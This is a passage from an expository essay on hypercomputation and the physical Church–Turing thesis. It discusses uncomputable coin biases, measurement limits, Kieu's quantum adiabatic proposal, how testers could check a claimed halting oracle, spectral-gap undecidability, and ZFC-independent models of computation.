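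Arrighi and Dowek's version of Gandy's theorem excludes uncomputable constants by assumption, so it cannot help decide whether they exist. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) correctly observes that nobody has shown any proposed hypercomputer to be physically realisable. But it gives the Church–Turing thesis as the reason, which is circular if the question is whether the physical form of that thesis is true. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) agrees with Copeland and Shagrir that nobody knows whether any of the physical forms of the thesis holds.

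### Biased and fair coins

A coin can also store an uncomputable number as the probability p that it lands heads. We can estimate p by tossing the coin many times and calculating the fraction of heads. Kieu uses a standard bound for such estimates in *Quantum adiabatic algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem*. If the number of tosses is more than 1/(4ε²δ), the fraction is within ε of p with probability at least 1 − δ. For n binary digits, we set ε = 1/2ⁿ. If we accept a one-in-four chance of a worse estimate, δ is 1/4 and the bound is 4ⁿ tosses. Each extra digit therefore multiplies the bound by four.

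| Binary digits of p | Tosses | Time at a million tosses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10⁶ | 1 second |
| 20 | about 10¹² | 13 days |
| 30 | about 10¹⁸ | 37,000 years |
| 40 | about 10²⁴ | 38 billion years |

An estimate this close may still leave a digit in doubt, because 0.0111 and 0.1000 are close together but differ in every digit after the point. More tosses eventually resolve the doubt, since an uncomputable number cannot lie exactly on the boundary. Someone with a coin of bias τ and unlimited time could therefore answer any halting question with as small a chance of error as they liked.

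In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that a Turing machine that can toss a fair coin computes no functions that an ordinary Turing machine cannot. As Hodges summarises their theorem, the same is true of any coin with a computable bias. If the bias is uncomputable, the machine can compute whatever is computable relative to that number. Hodges remarks that the randomness then only copies out the uncomputable number already present in the coin.

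*Three counterexamples refuting Kieu's plan for "quantum adiabatic hypercomputation"* (Smith, 2005) gives a short proof that tossing a fair coin does not enable a machine to solve the halting problem. Suppose that a coin-tossing machine answers every halting question correctly with probability above 2/3, and that its expected running time is always finite. An ordinary machine can then simulate it on every possible sequence of n tosses, increasing n until fewer than 1% of the sequences leave it unfinished. With ten tosses, for example, there are 1,024 sequences, and perhaps 800 lead to "yes", 215 to "no" and 9 to no answer yet. More than half of the sequences must lead to the correct answer, so the ordinary machine prints "yes". The ordinary machine would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the coin-tossing machine cannot exist.

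This is consistent with Church's result that no infinite random sequence is computable. A second run produces a different sequence, so the coin does not compute any function that we could choose in advance. Potgieter mentions a similar result, that a Turing machine almost surely cannot approximate the values of the mathematical version of Brownian motion, the random jostling of a particle in a fluid. Potgieter concludes that the physical thesis is false if the result of any physical process counts as "physically computed". But the jostling particle is not a counterexample to the modest thesis.

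### What a measurement can extract

Measuring the coin's bias is very slow, but other instruments might be quicker. *Limits to measurement in experiments governed by algorithms* (Beggs, Costa and Tucker, 2009) analysed an experiment in which a Turing machine measures an unknown mass μ between 0 and 1. The mass is at rest, and the machine fires a test particle of mass m at it at about one metre per second. The test particle bounces back if m is less than μ and continues forward if m is greater. The machine waits until the particle has travelled a metre from the collision, then chooses the next test mass halfway between the current bounds on μ.

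By Newton's laws, the wait is (m + μ)/|m − μ| seconds, which gets longer as m approaches μ. Here is how the measurement would go if μ were 0.3, or 0.010011… in binary.

| Test mass m | Result | Next digit of μ | Wait in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | forward | 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | back | 1 | 11 |
| 0.375 | forward | 0 | 9 |
| 0.3125 | forward | 0 | 49 |
| 0.28125 | back | 1 | 31 |
| 0.296875 | back | 1 | 191 |

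The waits vary, but measuring μ to within 1/2ⁿ takes a time of order 2ⁿ, which is less than the coin's 4ⁿ but still exponential. The collision experiment therefore yields about 30 digits in a billion seconds, whereas Siegelmann and Sontag's networks can read a digit every few steps and so can use hundreds of millions of digits in a billion steps.

Beggs and colleagues found that a Turing machine connected to the experiment can solve the problems in P/log\* in polynomial time. An ordinary machine could solve these problems in polynomial time if it also received some extra digits, whose number grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. The result is the same whether the machine can set the test mass exactly or only to any accuracy it chooses. If the test mass has a fixed random error, the machine can still solve the problems in BPP//log\*, a version of the class for machines that use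 random choices. It can fire many particles at the same setting, and the fraction that bounce back depends on μ, as the fraction of heads depends on a coin's bias.

Even so few digits would let a device compute more than a Turing machine can. Suppose that μ stores the halting answers, and that the nth halting question is written as a row of 2ⁿ strokes. Reading n digits of μ takes a time of order 2ⁿ, which is roughly proportional to the length of the question. Slow measurement therefore limits how fast such a device could answer, but it does not make the device equivalent to a Turing machine.

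Another of their theorems shows that, for uncountably many masses, no experimental procedure run by a Turing machine can determine more than finitely many digits, however long it runs. Other uncomputable masses can be measured, and one universal procedure works for every mass that any procedure can measure.

*A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) reports that BPP//log\* is an upper limit on what a broad class of such experiments can compute in polynomial time. The experiments can exceed this limit if the rules for exchanging data between machine and experiment are uncomputable. All these results concern the resources needed to read a quantity that already exists, and making one may take more. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) describes Ed Blakey's analysis, in which some devices must be manufactured with infinite precision, a requirement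 that outweighs the exponential resources needed for measurement.

### A wave with a computable beginning

Davis's objection applies less directly when all the initial data are computable. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave that starts from such data. A Turing machine can calculate the wave's initial height at any point to any accuracy, and the wave equation determines everything that happens afterwards, but the wave after one unit of time is not computable.

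In a simplified example of how this can happen, a wave in three-dimensional space starts at rest, with an initial height f(r) that depends only on the distance r from a centre. If waves travel one unit of distance per unit of time, the height at the centre at time t is f(t) + t × f′(t), where f′(t) is the slope of f at distance t. The disturbances from all points at distance t reach the centre together, and this focusing makes the height there depend on the initial slope.

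We choose f so that f(1) = 0 and the slope at r = 1 is τ. Let τₙ be the value after n stages of the process that approaches τ from below. We divide the space near r = 1 into thinner and thinner shells on both sides. The nth shell lies at distances between 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ and 1/2ⁿ from r = 1. We give f the slope τₙ in the nth shell, with smooth joins between shells, so the slope approaches τ as r approaches 1.

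The height f is still computable. A Turing machine needs only the first few values of τₙ to find it to within 1/2ᵏ, because it can ignore everything closer to r = 1 than 1/2ᵏ. No slope is greater than 1, so the ignored part changes the height by at most 1/2ᵏ. But the height at the centre at time 1 is f(1) + f′(1) = τ, which no Turing machine can compute.

Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in 2002 that this probably doesn't help in building a computer more powerful than a Turing machine. They proved that a Turing machine can calculate how a wave develops if it is given the initial wave's slopes as well as its heights. They proved a similar result using a measure of the distance between waves that takes slopes into account.

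In the example, the computable description gives only the heights. Suppose an engineer sets up the wave with every height correct to within a millionth of a unit. A ripple a millionth of a unit high and about six millionths long would go undetected, but it could change the slope at r = 1, and so the height at the centre, by as much as 1. To get n digits of τ out, the engineer would have to control the slope at r = 1 to n digits, which means knowing those digits beforehand, so Davis's objection applies after all. The shells also get too thin to make, since the 33rd is thinner than an atom if one unit is a metre.

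Borsten and Kim treat the physical thesis as a family of claims, one for each physical theory, which can be true for some theories and false for others. Even for the wave equation alone, whether the thesis is true depends on whether knowing a wave means knowing only its heights or also its slopes.

*Chaitin Phase Transition* (2024) gives a more recent example, a model similar to those physicists use for matter. The model abruptly changes phase when an adjustable quantity reaches Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. This number is uncomputable, although every microscopic detail of the model is computable. But learning n digits of it from the model would require adjusting the quantity to n digits, and phase changes are perfectly sharp only in infinitely large systems. Results about the spectral gap, the energy needed to excite a material from its lowest-energy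 state, also depend on infinite size.

### Kieu's quantum search

The physicist Tien Kieu proposed a quantum method, also starting from computable data, that was intended to solve Hilbert's tenth problem. The problem asks for a procedure to determine whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no Turing machine can do this. Any method that could do it could also be used to solve the halting problem.

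Kieu proposed encoding the equation in the energy of a quantum system. Suppose the system can hold any number x of particles, and its energy with x particles is the square of the equation's left-hand side. Its lowest possible energy is then 0 if the equation has a solution, and at least 1 if it does not.

| Particles x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for 3x − 6 = 0 | 36 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 36 |
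| Energy for 3x − 5 = 0 | 25 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 49 |

An equation with several unknowns needs one kind of particle for each. The method starts with a simpler system whose lowest-energy state is known:

1. Prepare the system in that state.
2. Gradually replace the simple energy rule with the one for the equation, over a time T.
3. Measure the number of particles.
4. Repeat this many times. If one result comes up more than half the time, treat it as the lowest-energy state and check whether it solves the equation. Otherwise choose a longer T and start again.

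The quantum adiabatic theorem guarantees that if the change is slow enough, the system almost certainly ends in its lowest-energy state. The duration of the change, T, must be much greater than 1/g², where g is the smallest gap between the two lowest energies during the change. In general, nobody knows how to calculate g beforehand. Kieu's fourth step was meant to make calculating g unnecessary by identifying the lowest-energy state whatever the value of T.

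Critics say the method fails at that step. Kieu proved the rule for systems with two energy levels and argued that it extended to larger ones, but Smith found counterexamples with four or more levels. One uses a version of Kieu's system limited to at most four particles. Its lowest-energy state has four particles and energy 1, but when T is about 13.3, a measurement finds the state with no particles, which has energy 2, more than 99.9% of the time. Under Kieu's rule, the procedure would stop there and accept the wrong state.

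In *On the identification of the ground state based on occupation probabilities*, Kieu replied that a suitable choice of some parameter always removes the trouble in this truncated example. This defends the method against one counterexample, but the method needs a rule that works for every equation without anyone knowing the lowest state beforehand. Davis had doubted the proposal before Smith's paper appeared. In *Tien Kieu and the Quantum Adiabatic Theorem* (2004), he described Kieu as sincere but noted that Kieu had not convinced experts on the theorem.

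There is also a general reason to expect the rule to fail. If a Turing machine can calculate how Kieu's systems evolve over any finite time, it can calculate the probabilities in step 4 without an experiment. A reliable stopping rule would then let an ordinary computer solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which has been proved impossible. So either the rule is unreliable or no Turing machine can calculate the evolution.

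Smith used the same reasoning to prove that, if Turing machines can simulate such systems, no algorithm can find a long enough T for every one of them. *Undecidable problems associated with variational quantum algorithms* (2025) cites this as an established result but omits the condition that Turing machines can simulate the systems.

Hagar and Korolev (2007) explain in *Quantum Hypercomputation* that without the rule, the method can still confirm that an equation has a solution, but not that it has none. If a measurement gives energy 0, we can substitute the numbers into the equation and check that they solve it. If the energy is greater than 0, the equation may have no solution, or the change may have been too fast, and we cannot tell which without knowing how large T has to be. An ordinary computer that tries one number after another has the same limitation. The required T is always finite,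 but that does not mean we can compute it. For example, among the Turing machines with k states that stop on a given input, one runs longest, and its running time is also finite. No Turing machine can compute that time for every k, because doing so would solve the halting problem.

Kieu argued that Turing's proof does not apply to his method because the method is probabilistic. By the 1956 theorem, however, randomness adds computing power only if the probabilities are uncomputable. Hodges points out that the probabilities in Kieu's method develop deterministically from the initial conditions, and he concludes that any extra power would have to come from infinite precision.

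For example, the equation x² = 2y² has no solution in positive whole numbers, because √2 is irrational. But if the apparatus represents the coefficient 2 as 1.999396, an error of about 0.03%, then x = 707 and y = 500 is an exact solution, because 1.999396 is the square of 707/500. The apparatus would then give the wrong answer. Fractions can have squares as close to 2 as one likes, so the same thing can happen however small the error is. Smith used this to prove that no method like Kieu's can solve all such equations unless the system is built with infinite precision.

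## Whether an experiment could reveal a device that beats the Turing machine

Suppose someone builds a machine of this kind and delivers it in a sealed box. A user enters the number of a Turing machine p and an input x, and a minute later the box displays either "halts" or "never halts". The designer claims every answer is correct. Testers can judge this claim only from the box's answers.

### What a record of answers can show

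Whatever answers the testers record, some Turing machine gives the same ones. Suppose they have asked k questions, where k can be any finite number. We can write a machine whose table contains all k questions with the box's answers. It reads its input one symbol at a time, and its internal state tracks which of the k questions match the symbols read so far. If the whole input matches one of them, the machine prints the recorded answer. If not, it prints "never halts". The machine needs only finitely many states because the questions are finite in number and length.

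The record cannot show that the box is an ordinary computer either. If we keep the k recorded answers and use the values of the halting function for all other questions, we get an uncomputable function that also fits the record.

But each record needs its own table. If the box is genuine, no single machine matches it forever, and the testers can refute any rival program they name. Suppose a program M gives some answer to every halting question. From M, the testers build the machine D of the halting proof, which does the opposite of what M answers when D is run on its own number. They run M on this case, work out from its answer whether D really stops, and check that the box gets it right. This eliminates M, but infinitely many other programs remain.

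A fraudulent designer would probably not use a lookup table, since the box could instead contain a fast computer that runs p for a trillion steps, displays "halts" if p has stopped by then, and otherwise displays "never halts". The box would be wrong only about machines that stop after more than a trillion steps, and a tester could expose a mistake only by running such a machine for more steps than the box did.

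### Checking a single answer

The obvious way to check an answer is to run p on x and watch.

| Box's answer | What p really does | What running p shows |
|---|---|---|
| halts | stops | The run ends and confirms the answer |
| halts | runs forever | The run never ends, so it never refutes the answer |
| never halts | stops | The run ends and refutes the answer |
| never halts | runs forever | The run never ends, so it never confirms the answer |

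The testers can remove the difficulty in the second row by also asking how many steps p takes to halt. A genuine box could supply this number, because once it has determined that p halts, it can run p and count the steps. If p is still running after the stated number of steps, the answer was wrong. But no such number exists for "never halts", so running p can refute that answer but never confirm it.

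A mathematical proof can sometimes confirm that a program never halts. Copeland and Shagrir recount Pitowsky's story of a mathematician who wanted to know, in 1987, whether Fermat's last theorem was true. A program can search for positive whole numbers with xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ and n at least 3, and halt if it finds any. If a box had displayed "never halts" for this program in 1987, Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s would have confirmed the answer. But infinitely many true answers of this kind cannot be proved in ZFC, so testers who rely on it could never confirm them all.

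### A faster check for "halts"

Even a correct answer of "halts" may be impractical to check, because p might stop only after more steps than anyone could ever run. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) proved in "MIP* = RE" that a tester could in principle avoid the long run by questioning two powerful but untrustworthy helpers.

The result belongs to the theory of interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing time questions a prover with unlimited computing power. For example, a prover may want to convince the verifier that two networks of points and lines differ by more than the labels on their points. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. The prover can always tell if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same, in which case the probability of twenty correct answers in a row is less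 than one in a million.

With two provers who cannot communicate, the verifier can also compare their answers. Ji and colleagues let the provers share entangled particles and gave an efficient method for turning any Turing machine M into a game in which each prover receives one question and gives one answer. The provers have a strategy that always wins if M halts, but no strategy wins more than half the time if M never halts. The verifier's work depends on the length of M's table, not on how long M runs, so a few dozen rounds could provide overwhelming evidence that M halts, even if M takes 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

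The proof depends on compressing games. In the nth game of a series, the verifier runs M for n steps and lets the provers win if M has stopped. Otherwise they play a compressed version of a later game, which takes the verifier far less work than the original. If the provers can win a game with certainty, they can still do so after compression, and if their chance of winning is at most one half, it stays at most one half. To save work, the verifier makes the provers generate their own questions by measuring the entangled particles, and uses extra tests to catch them if they measure anything else. The verifier then spot-checks a proof that their answers were acceptable. Because each game leads to a later one, the first game covers every possible running time. If M never stops, each game requires more entanglement than the one before, so no finite amount lets the provers win the first game more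 than half the time.

The method shifts the burden to the provers, who may need an enormous amount of entanglement if M runs for a long time. Their success would not show that they are more powerful than a Turing machine, because if M halts, an ordinary computer can find a strategy that wins almost every time by searching through progressively larger strategies.

The check also cannot verify the answer "never halts", at least under the usual description of entanglement, in which each prover measures a separate system. In the commuting-operator model, both provers instead measure one shared system, and the only restriction is that the order of their measurements makes no difference. Lin (2025), in *MIPco = coRE*, proved that the result is reversed in this model. Every machine then has a game that the provers can win with certainty if it never halts, and less than half the time if it halts.

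If nature allowed this stronger kind of entanglement, and provers could exploit it, testers could quickly check the answer that no run can confirm. Nobody knows whether nature allows it. There is a game that would distinguish the two models, but Lin notes that its sets of questions and answers have about 10²⁰ members, far too many for an experiment. The testers would also have to know that the provers could not communicate, so they would be relying on a theory of the provers as well as on the answers.

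### The comparison with a laptop

No finite set of answers could refute the physical Church–Turing thesis, but that does not make the thesis untestable. If it did, nobody could test whether a laptop adds. A laptop has performed only finitely many additions, and infinitely many functions, some of them uncomputable, agree with addition on all of those and differ from it elsewhere.

We believe that laptops add correctly because we know how they work. A simple binary adder has one small circuit for each column of digits. Each circuit receives two digits and a carry, so an engineer can test all eight possible inputs. The circuits are identical, and each passes its carry to the next. It follows by induction that a row of these circuits can add numbers of any length if the row is long enough, so eight tests and a theory of the device support a claim about infinitely many sums.

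The case for a hypercomputer could have the same form. To show that a black-hole computer solves the halting problem, someone would test general relativity and the parts of the design, then derive from these that the whole device works. The lookup-table argument is a good reason to examine a device's inner workings as well as its outputs, but it doesn't show that examining them would be useless.

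Abbott, Calude and Svozil (2012), in *On Demons and Oracles*, argue in this way about a device that repeatedly prepares a quantum system in the same state and measures it. A theorem of Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker rules out assigning every possible measurement a result in advance, if the result must not depend on which compatible measurements accompany it. Abbott and colleagues go further and assume that none of the results the device records was fixed in advance. If a program could print the whole sequence of results, anyone running it could predict each one with certainty. Abbott and colleagues hold that a result that can be predicted with certainty was already fixed. Since this contradicts their assumption, they conclude that no program can print the sequence, which makes it uncomputable.

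No finite stretch of the device's output could establish that it beats the Turing machine, and the argument that it does depends on assumptions that some interpretations of quantum mechanics reject. The argument also does not provide a way to answer halting questions. Abbott and colleagues say they do not know what a Turing machine could compute with such a device attached.

The comparison with the laptop therefore answers the claim that the thesis is untestable in principle, but the evidence for the box would be weaker than the evidence for the laptop. An adder works even if the theory of its transistors is slightly wrong, because any voltage within a broad range counts as a 1. Most designs for hypercomputers have no such margin because they depend on unlimited precision. Their theory would have to hold far beyond any scale at which anyone had tested it. Testers can also check any particular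 sum by hand, but they would have no independent way to check many of the box's most interesting answers.

Experiments can therefore provide evidence about the physical thesis, but only indirectly, by testing physical laws. Abbott and colleagues point out that once we fix a mathematical system of physical laws, whether the thesis holds under those laws is a mathematical question.

### Evidence that would change opinion

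The best evidence for a hypercomputer would be a theory that had already passed many other tests and implied that a particular design works. The box's record would also be hard to dismiss if the box displayed "never halts" for hundreds of open problems and mathematicians later proved all of those answers correct. But a very good theorem-proving program could produce the same record, and without the theory, such a program would be the likelier explanation.

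Limits on the box's memory could help to exclude such a program. No program much shorter than n binary digits can print the first n digits of Chaitin's constant. If physicists showed that the box could store at most a million digits, and it produced two million correct digits of the constant, its answers could not come from an ordinary program inside it. But no one could fully confirm those digits by running programs, because the digits depend on which programs run forever.

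In the other direction, a single false answer of "never halts" would refute the box but not other designs. Strong evidence for the premises from which people have tried to derive the physical thesis should do more to support it. These premises include a finite density of information, computable constants and the impossibility of surviving a Cauchy horizon. Unavoidable noise in every continuous quantity would count against the analogue designs in particular. A successful theory of quantum gravity that implied all of this would be much better evidence than any number of failed boxes.

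### Uncomputable questions about ordinary matter

Physicists have proved that some questions about matter are algorithmically undecidable, but this doesn't mean they have discovered a hypercomputer, because a system can follow computable rules even if no algorithm answers every question about its future. Copeland and Shagrir describe an example due to Christopher Moore, in which a particle bounces between mirrors in a way that imitates a universal Turing machine. A computer can calculate each bounce from the one before, yet no algorithm determines, for every starting position, whether the particle will ever enter a certain region.

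The best-known result of this kind concerns the spectral gap. A material is gapped if its lowest-energy state is unique and the next possible energy is at least some fixed amount higher, however large the sample. It is gapless if, in the limit of infinite size, a continuous range of energies begins directly above the lowest one. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no algorithm can determine from a description of how neighbouring particles interact whether a material is gapped or gapless. For every number n, they defined a square grid of particles that has a gap of at least 1 if a universal Turing machine halts on n and is gapless if it does not.

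Their construction has four main parts:

1. The interactions are such that the lowest-energy state of a line of particles contains every stage of the machine's run in superposition.
2. The halting state costs a little extra energy. For a single run this cost shrinks towards zero as the line gets longer, so it would disappear in an infinite material.
3. A second layer of the material forms a pattern of tiles that never repeats and contains squares of many sizes, each four times as wide as the last. A copy of the run lies along one edge of every square. If the machine halts, every large enough square adds to the cost, and the total grows with the area of the grid.
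4. A gapless system shares the grid with these runs, and the particles also have one separate state of energy zero. If the total cost is large, it lifts the gapless system's energies out of the way and leaves the separate state alone at the bottom, with a gap above it. Otherwise the gapless system determines the lowest energies.

Making the material for n and measuring its gap would not solve the halting problem, because any real sample is finite, and an ordinary computer can calculate the energies of a finite sample, given enough time. Cubitt and colleagues point out that a sample can look gapless up to some enormous size and then suddenly acquire a gap of 1. No algorithm can calculate that size for every n. A gap of this kind would therefore indicate that the machine halts, but its absence might only mean that the sample was too small, just as a machine that is still running might halt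 later.

The experimenter would also have to set the interactions very precisely, because they contain the digits of n. Cubitt and colleagues say that an arbitrarily small change in the interactions can take the material through any number of transitions between gapped and gapless. They describe their models as highly artificial.

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extended the theorem to chains of particles, and *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024) extended it to more symmetrical models. The earlier proofs assumed particular conditions at the edges of the material. Xu, Schötz and colleagues removed this limitation in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) by considering only the interior of an infinite chain. They found an algorithm that produces upper limits on the gap arbitrarily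 close to its true value, and proved that no algorithm can do the same with lower limits. In their chains, the gap is zero if the machine halts and at least 4 if it does not. An upper limit below 4 therefore confirms that the machine halts, but no upper limit can confirm that it runs forever.

At least one of these results can fail under a small disturbance. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) studies the original chain, in which special marker particles divide the line into segments that each contain a run. After an exact cancellation, each segment lowers the energy by only a tiny amount, which shrinks rapidly as the segment gets longer. If every marker adds an extra energy ε, however small, this increase outweighs the reduction beyond a certain length. Only machines that halt within that length can then affect the gap,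 so a computer can determine the gap by examining finitely many short chains. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia proved this for one kind of disturbance. It is unclear whether the same is true in two dimensions, where a rigid pattern of tiles replaces the markers.

The spectral gap theorem thus bears on the super-bold thesis that a Turing machine can answer every question about physical behaviour. It is not evidence against the modest thesis, because none of these materials gives anyone the values of the halting function.

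### Whether undecidability rules out a simulated universe

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, draw a much stronger conclusion, that our universe is "definitely not a simulation". They treat the future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system with a finite or listable set of axioms, ordinary rules of inference and enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply. If such a system is consistent, it cannot prove some true statements. They say these correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic states of certain black holes, and they cite the spectral gap theorem as evidence that undecidable facts occur in physics. To account for such facts, they add a "truth predicate" that no algorithm can reproduce, and suppose it is part of nature. A simulation runs an algorithm, so it would leave the predicate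 out.

The weak step is from what a theory can prove to what a program can run. *Provability vs. Execution*, a reply by Evan Redden, illustrates this with the Game of Life. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary pattern will ever settle down, but a computer can easily produce the next grid because the rules don't depend on what eventually happens to the pattern. A simulation of the universe would fail for the reason Faizal and colleagues give only if the change from one physical state to the next depended on the answer to an undecidable question. One candidate they suggest is collapse, the change of a quantum superposition into a single result. They argue that any proper mechanism for collapse must be non-algorithmic because quantum logic is undecidable, and they count theories in which gravity triggers collapse as instances. This repeats the weak step, because even if no algorithm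 settles every question in a logic, a particular collapse need not depend on the answer to such a question. The spectral gap is not an example either, because a finite sample changes from moment to moment whether or not anyone can determine the gap of an infinite one.

They also misstate Chaitin's theorem. Chaitin proved that a theory cannot show, for any particular string, that the string's complexity exceeds a certain limit, where complexity means the length of the shortest program that prints the string. They state instead that a theory cannot settle any sentence whose own complexity exceeds the limit. That is false, because if s is a very long random string, the sentence "s = s" is about as complex as s but has a one-line proof.

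Redden's reply does not establish that a computer could simulate the universe. That claim, the bold physical thesis, would be false if, for example, nature produced endless random digits. But an uncomputable process in our universe would rule out an exact simulation only on a computer equivalent to a Turing machine. The conclusion of Faizal and colleagues also needs the premise that the simulators have no more powerful computer, and they might have one if they live under different physical laws.

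## Models whose power cannot be settled by proof

We can define a model of computation exactly and still be unable to prove from the standard axioms whether it is more powerful than the Turing machine. Gödel's incompleteness theorems apply to this question, but they do not establish the broader claim that nobody could simulate the universe.

### The second incompleteness theorem

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if a program can list its axioms and it contains enough arithmetic to describe Turing machines. The proof in defuse.ca's *godel second incompleteness theorem by turing machines* uses a machine M that takes the number of a machine X as input. M searches the theory's proofs and stops if it finds one showing that X never stops when given its own number. Suppose we run M on its own number. If the theory proved that this run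 never stops, M would find the proof and stop. The theory could then also prove that the run stops, by checking its steps, so it would be inconsistent. If the theory is consistent, M therefore finds no such proof and runs forever. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside the theory, so a theory that proved its own consistency would also prove that the run never stops, which would make it inconsistent.

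### A model that depends on ZFC

Take the ordinary Turing machine and add one instruction, ASK, which reads the number of a machine p and an input x from the tape and returns 0 or 1 according to this table:

| | p stops on x | p never stops on x |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC is consistent | 0 | 0 |
| ZFC is inconsistent | 1 | 0 |

This model is no more powerful than the Turing machine if and only if ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, ASK always returns 0, so replacing it in any program with an instruction that writes 0 gives an ordinary Turing machine that computes the same function. If ZFC is inconsistent, ASK computes the halting function, which no Turing machine can compute.

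ZFC can prove this equivalence, so if it also proved that the model is no more powerful than the Turing machine, it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot do that unless it is inconsistent.

We need a slightly stronger assumption to show that ZFC cannot refute the statement either. A refutation would be a ZFC proof that ZFC is inconsistent, and a consistent theory can prove something false. For example, if ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", because otherwise ZFC would prove its own consistency. It is enough to assume that ZFC never proves that a machine stops when it actually runs forever. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* (2018) describes how a theory could wrongly prove that a machine stops. The theory's "natural numbers" might include extra objects larger than all of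 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the machine might "stop" after one of these nonstandard numbers of steps.

Even without a proof in ZFC, anyone who believes that ZFC is consistent should conclude that ASK always returns 0. A stronger theory, which adds the consistency of ZFC as an axiom, can prove this. But we could then redefine ASK in terms of the stronger theory, which would not be able to settle the new version.

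Swapping the two rows of the table gives a model that is more powerful than the Turing machine if and only if ZFC is consistent. ZFC cannot prove that this model is more powerful either, so the difficulty also arises in proving that a model has extra power.

### Why this leaves the Church–Turing thesis open

Nobody would propose ASK as a way to calculate anything, and it does not contradict the Church–Turing thesis, whichever row of the table is true. If ZFC is consistent, the model computes only what Turing machines compute. If it is inconsistent, the model computes more, but a person with pencil and paper could not carry out ASK, so programs that use it would not be effective methods.

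The thesis could therefore still be provable from premises that people accept. Dershowitz and Gurevich's theorem shows how the two questions come apart. In its wider form, an algorithm may start with any recursive operation. ASK is recursive exactly if ZFC is consistent, so ZFC cannot prove that programs with ASK satisfy the postulates. It can still prove that every algorithm that does satisfy them computes a recursive function. (Logicians have proved that one formal principle called "Church's thesis" is independent, but that principle is an axiom for constructive arithmetic.)

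### No algorithm compares every model

The same construction works with any Turing machine in place of the search for a contradiction in ZFC. For each number e, there is a model whose extra instruction returns the halting answer if machine e stops on a blank tape, and 0 otherwise. By the same argument, this model is more powerful than the Turing machine if and only if machine e stops.

Suppose an algorithm could determine from a model's description whether the model is more powerful than the Turing machine. To find out whether machine p stops on input x, we would build a machine e that writes x on a blank tape and then runs p. We would then apply the algorithm to a description of the model for e. This would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

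One choice of e also removes the need for the extra assumption about ZFC. It uses a trick that the American logician J. Barkley Rosser published in 1936. Let R be a machine that, like M, searches for ZFC proofs about its own run. If it first finds a proof that it never stops, it stops. If it first finds a proof that it stops, it enters an endless loop. Suppose ZFC proves one of these statements. R would then find a proof and do the opposite. ZFC could prove this too, with a proof that traces R's steps up to that point, so ZFC would be inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, it therefore proves neither statement, and R searches forever. The model for R is then no more powerful than the Turing machine, but ZFC can neither prove nor refute this.

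#### A harder comparison

In this family of models, a Turing machine can confirm that a model is more powerful by running e until it stops. A theorem about computably listed sets gives a family for which even that is impossible. A set is computably listed if some Turing machine prints its members one after another, in any order. The set of machines that halt is an example. A Turing machine with an oracle for a computably listed set is more powerful than an ordinary Turing machine exactly when the set is not computable.

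A listed set is computable exactly when some machine lists the numbers that are not in it. To test whether a number belongs to the set, we can run both machines and wait for the number to appear on one of the lists. The claim that a listed set is computable therefore has three layers: there is a second machine such that, for every number, there is a stage at which the number has appeared on one of the two lists. The lists must also have no number in common, but this condition doesn't add a layer, because we can check for each number n that the lists don't overlap after n steps.

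Logicians call statements of the form "there is … for every … there is …" Σ⁰₃. The theorem is that deciding which listed sets are computable is Σ⁰₃-complete, which means that a Turing machine can convert any other question of this form into a question about whether some listed set is computable. The problem is therefore much harder than the halting problem. A Turing machine with an oracle for the halting problem cannot decide it, and neither can one with an oracle for the halting problem of those oracle machines. Deciding it requires an oracle for the halting problem of this second kind of oracle machine.

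### The same switch in classical mechanics

In 1991 Newton da Costa and Francisco Antônio Doria found similar results about classical mechanics. They considered systems whose motion follows from an explicit formula for their total energy, called the Hamiltonian. They built on Daniel Richardson's method for translating questions about whole numbers into questions about ordinary functions.

The method uses the fact that sin²(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. The equation 3x − 6 = 0 has the whole-number solution 2, so the expression (3x − 6)² + sin²(πx) is zero when x = 2. For 3x − 5 = 0, the corresponding expression is never zero, because its first part is zero only at x = 5/3, where its second part is 3/4. Since no algorithm solves Hilbert's tenth problem, none can determine for every expression of this kind, with any number of unknowns, whether it is ever zero.

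Further steps turn the expression into a term θ that equals 1 if the equation has a solution and 0 if it does not. One can then write an energy formula A + θB, where A describes a system with simple, predictable motion and B is an interaction that would make the motion chaotic. No algorithm can tell for every such formula whether the motion is chaotic. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) explains that this is because no algorithm can always tell whether a term in the formula is zero.

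ZFC cannot settle some individual cases either. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Merlin Carl and Boris Moroz constructed an equation in 2012 that has a solution if and only if a set theory called NBG is inconsistent. NBG proves the same statements about sets as ZFC, so if either is inconsistent, both are. If ZFC is consistent, it therefore cannot prove that the motion is simple when θ comes from that equation.

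In these examples, the difficulty is finding out which system the formula describes. θ has the same role as the condition "machine e stops", and once we know its value, the formula describes an ordinary mechanical system. Moore's particle bouncing between mirrors is a stronger example for physics because the particle's motion itself simulates a Turing machine.

### Explicit machines that ZFC cannot settle

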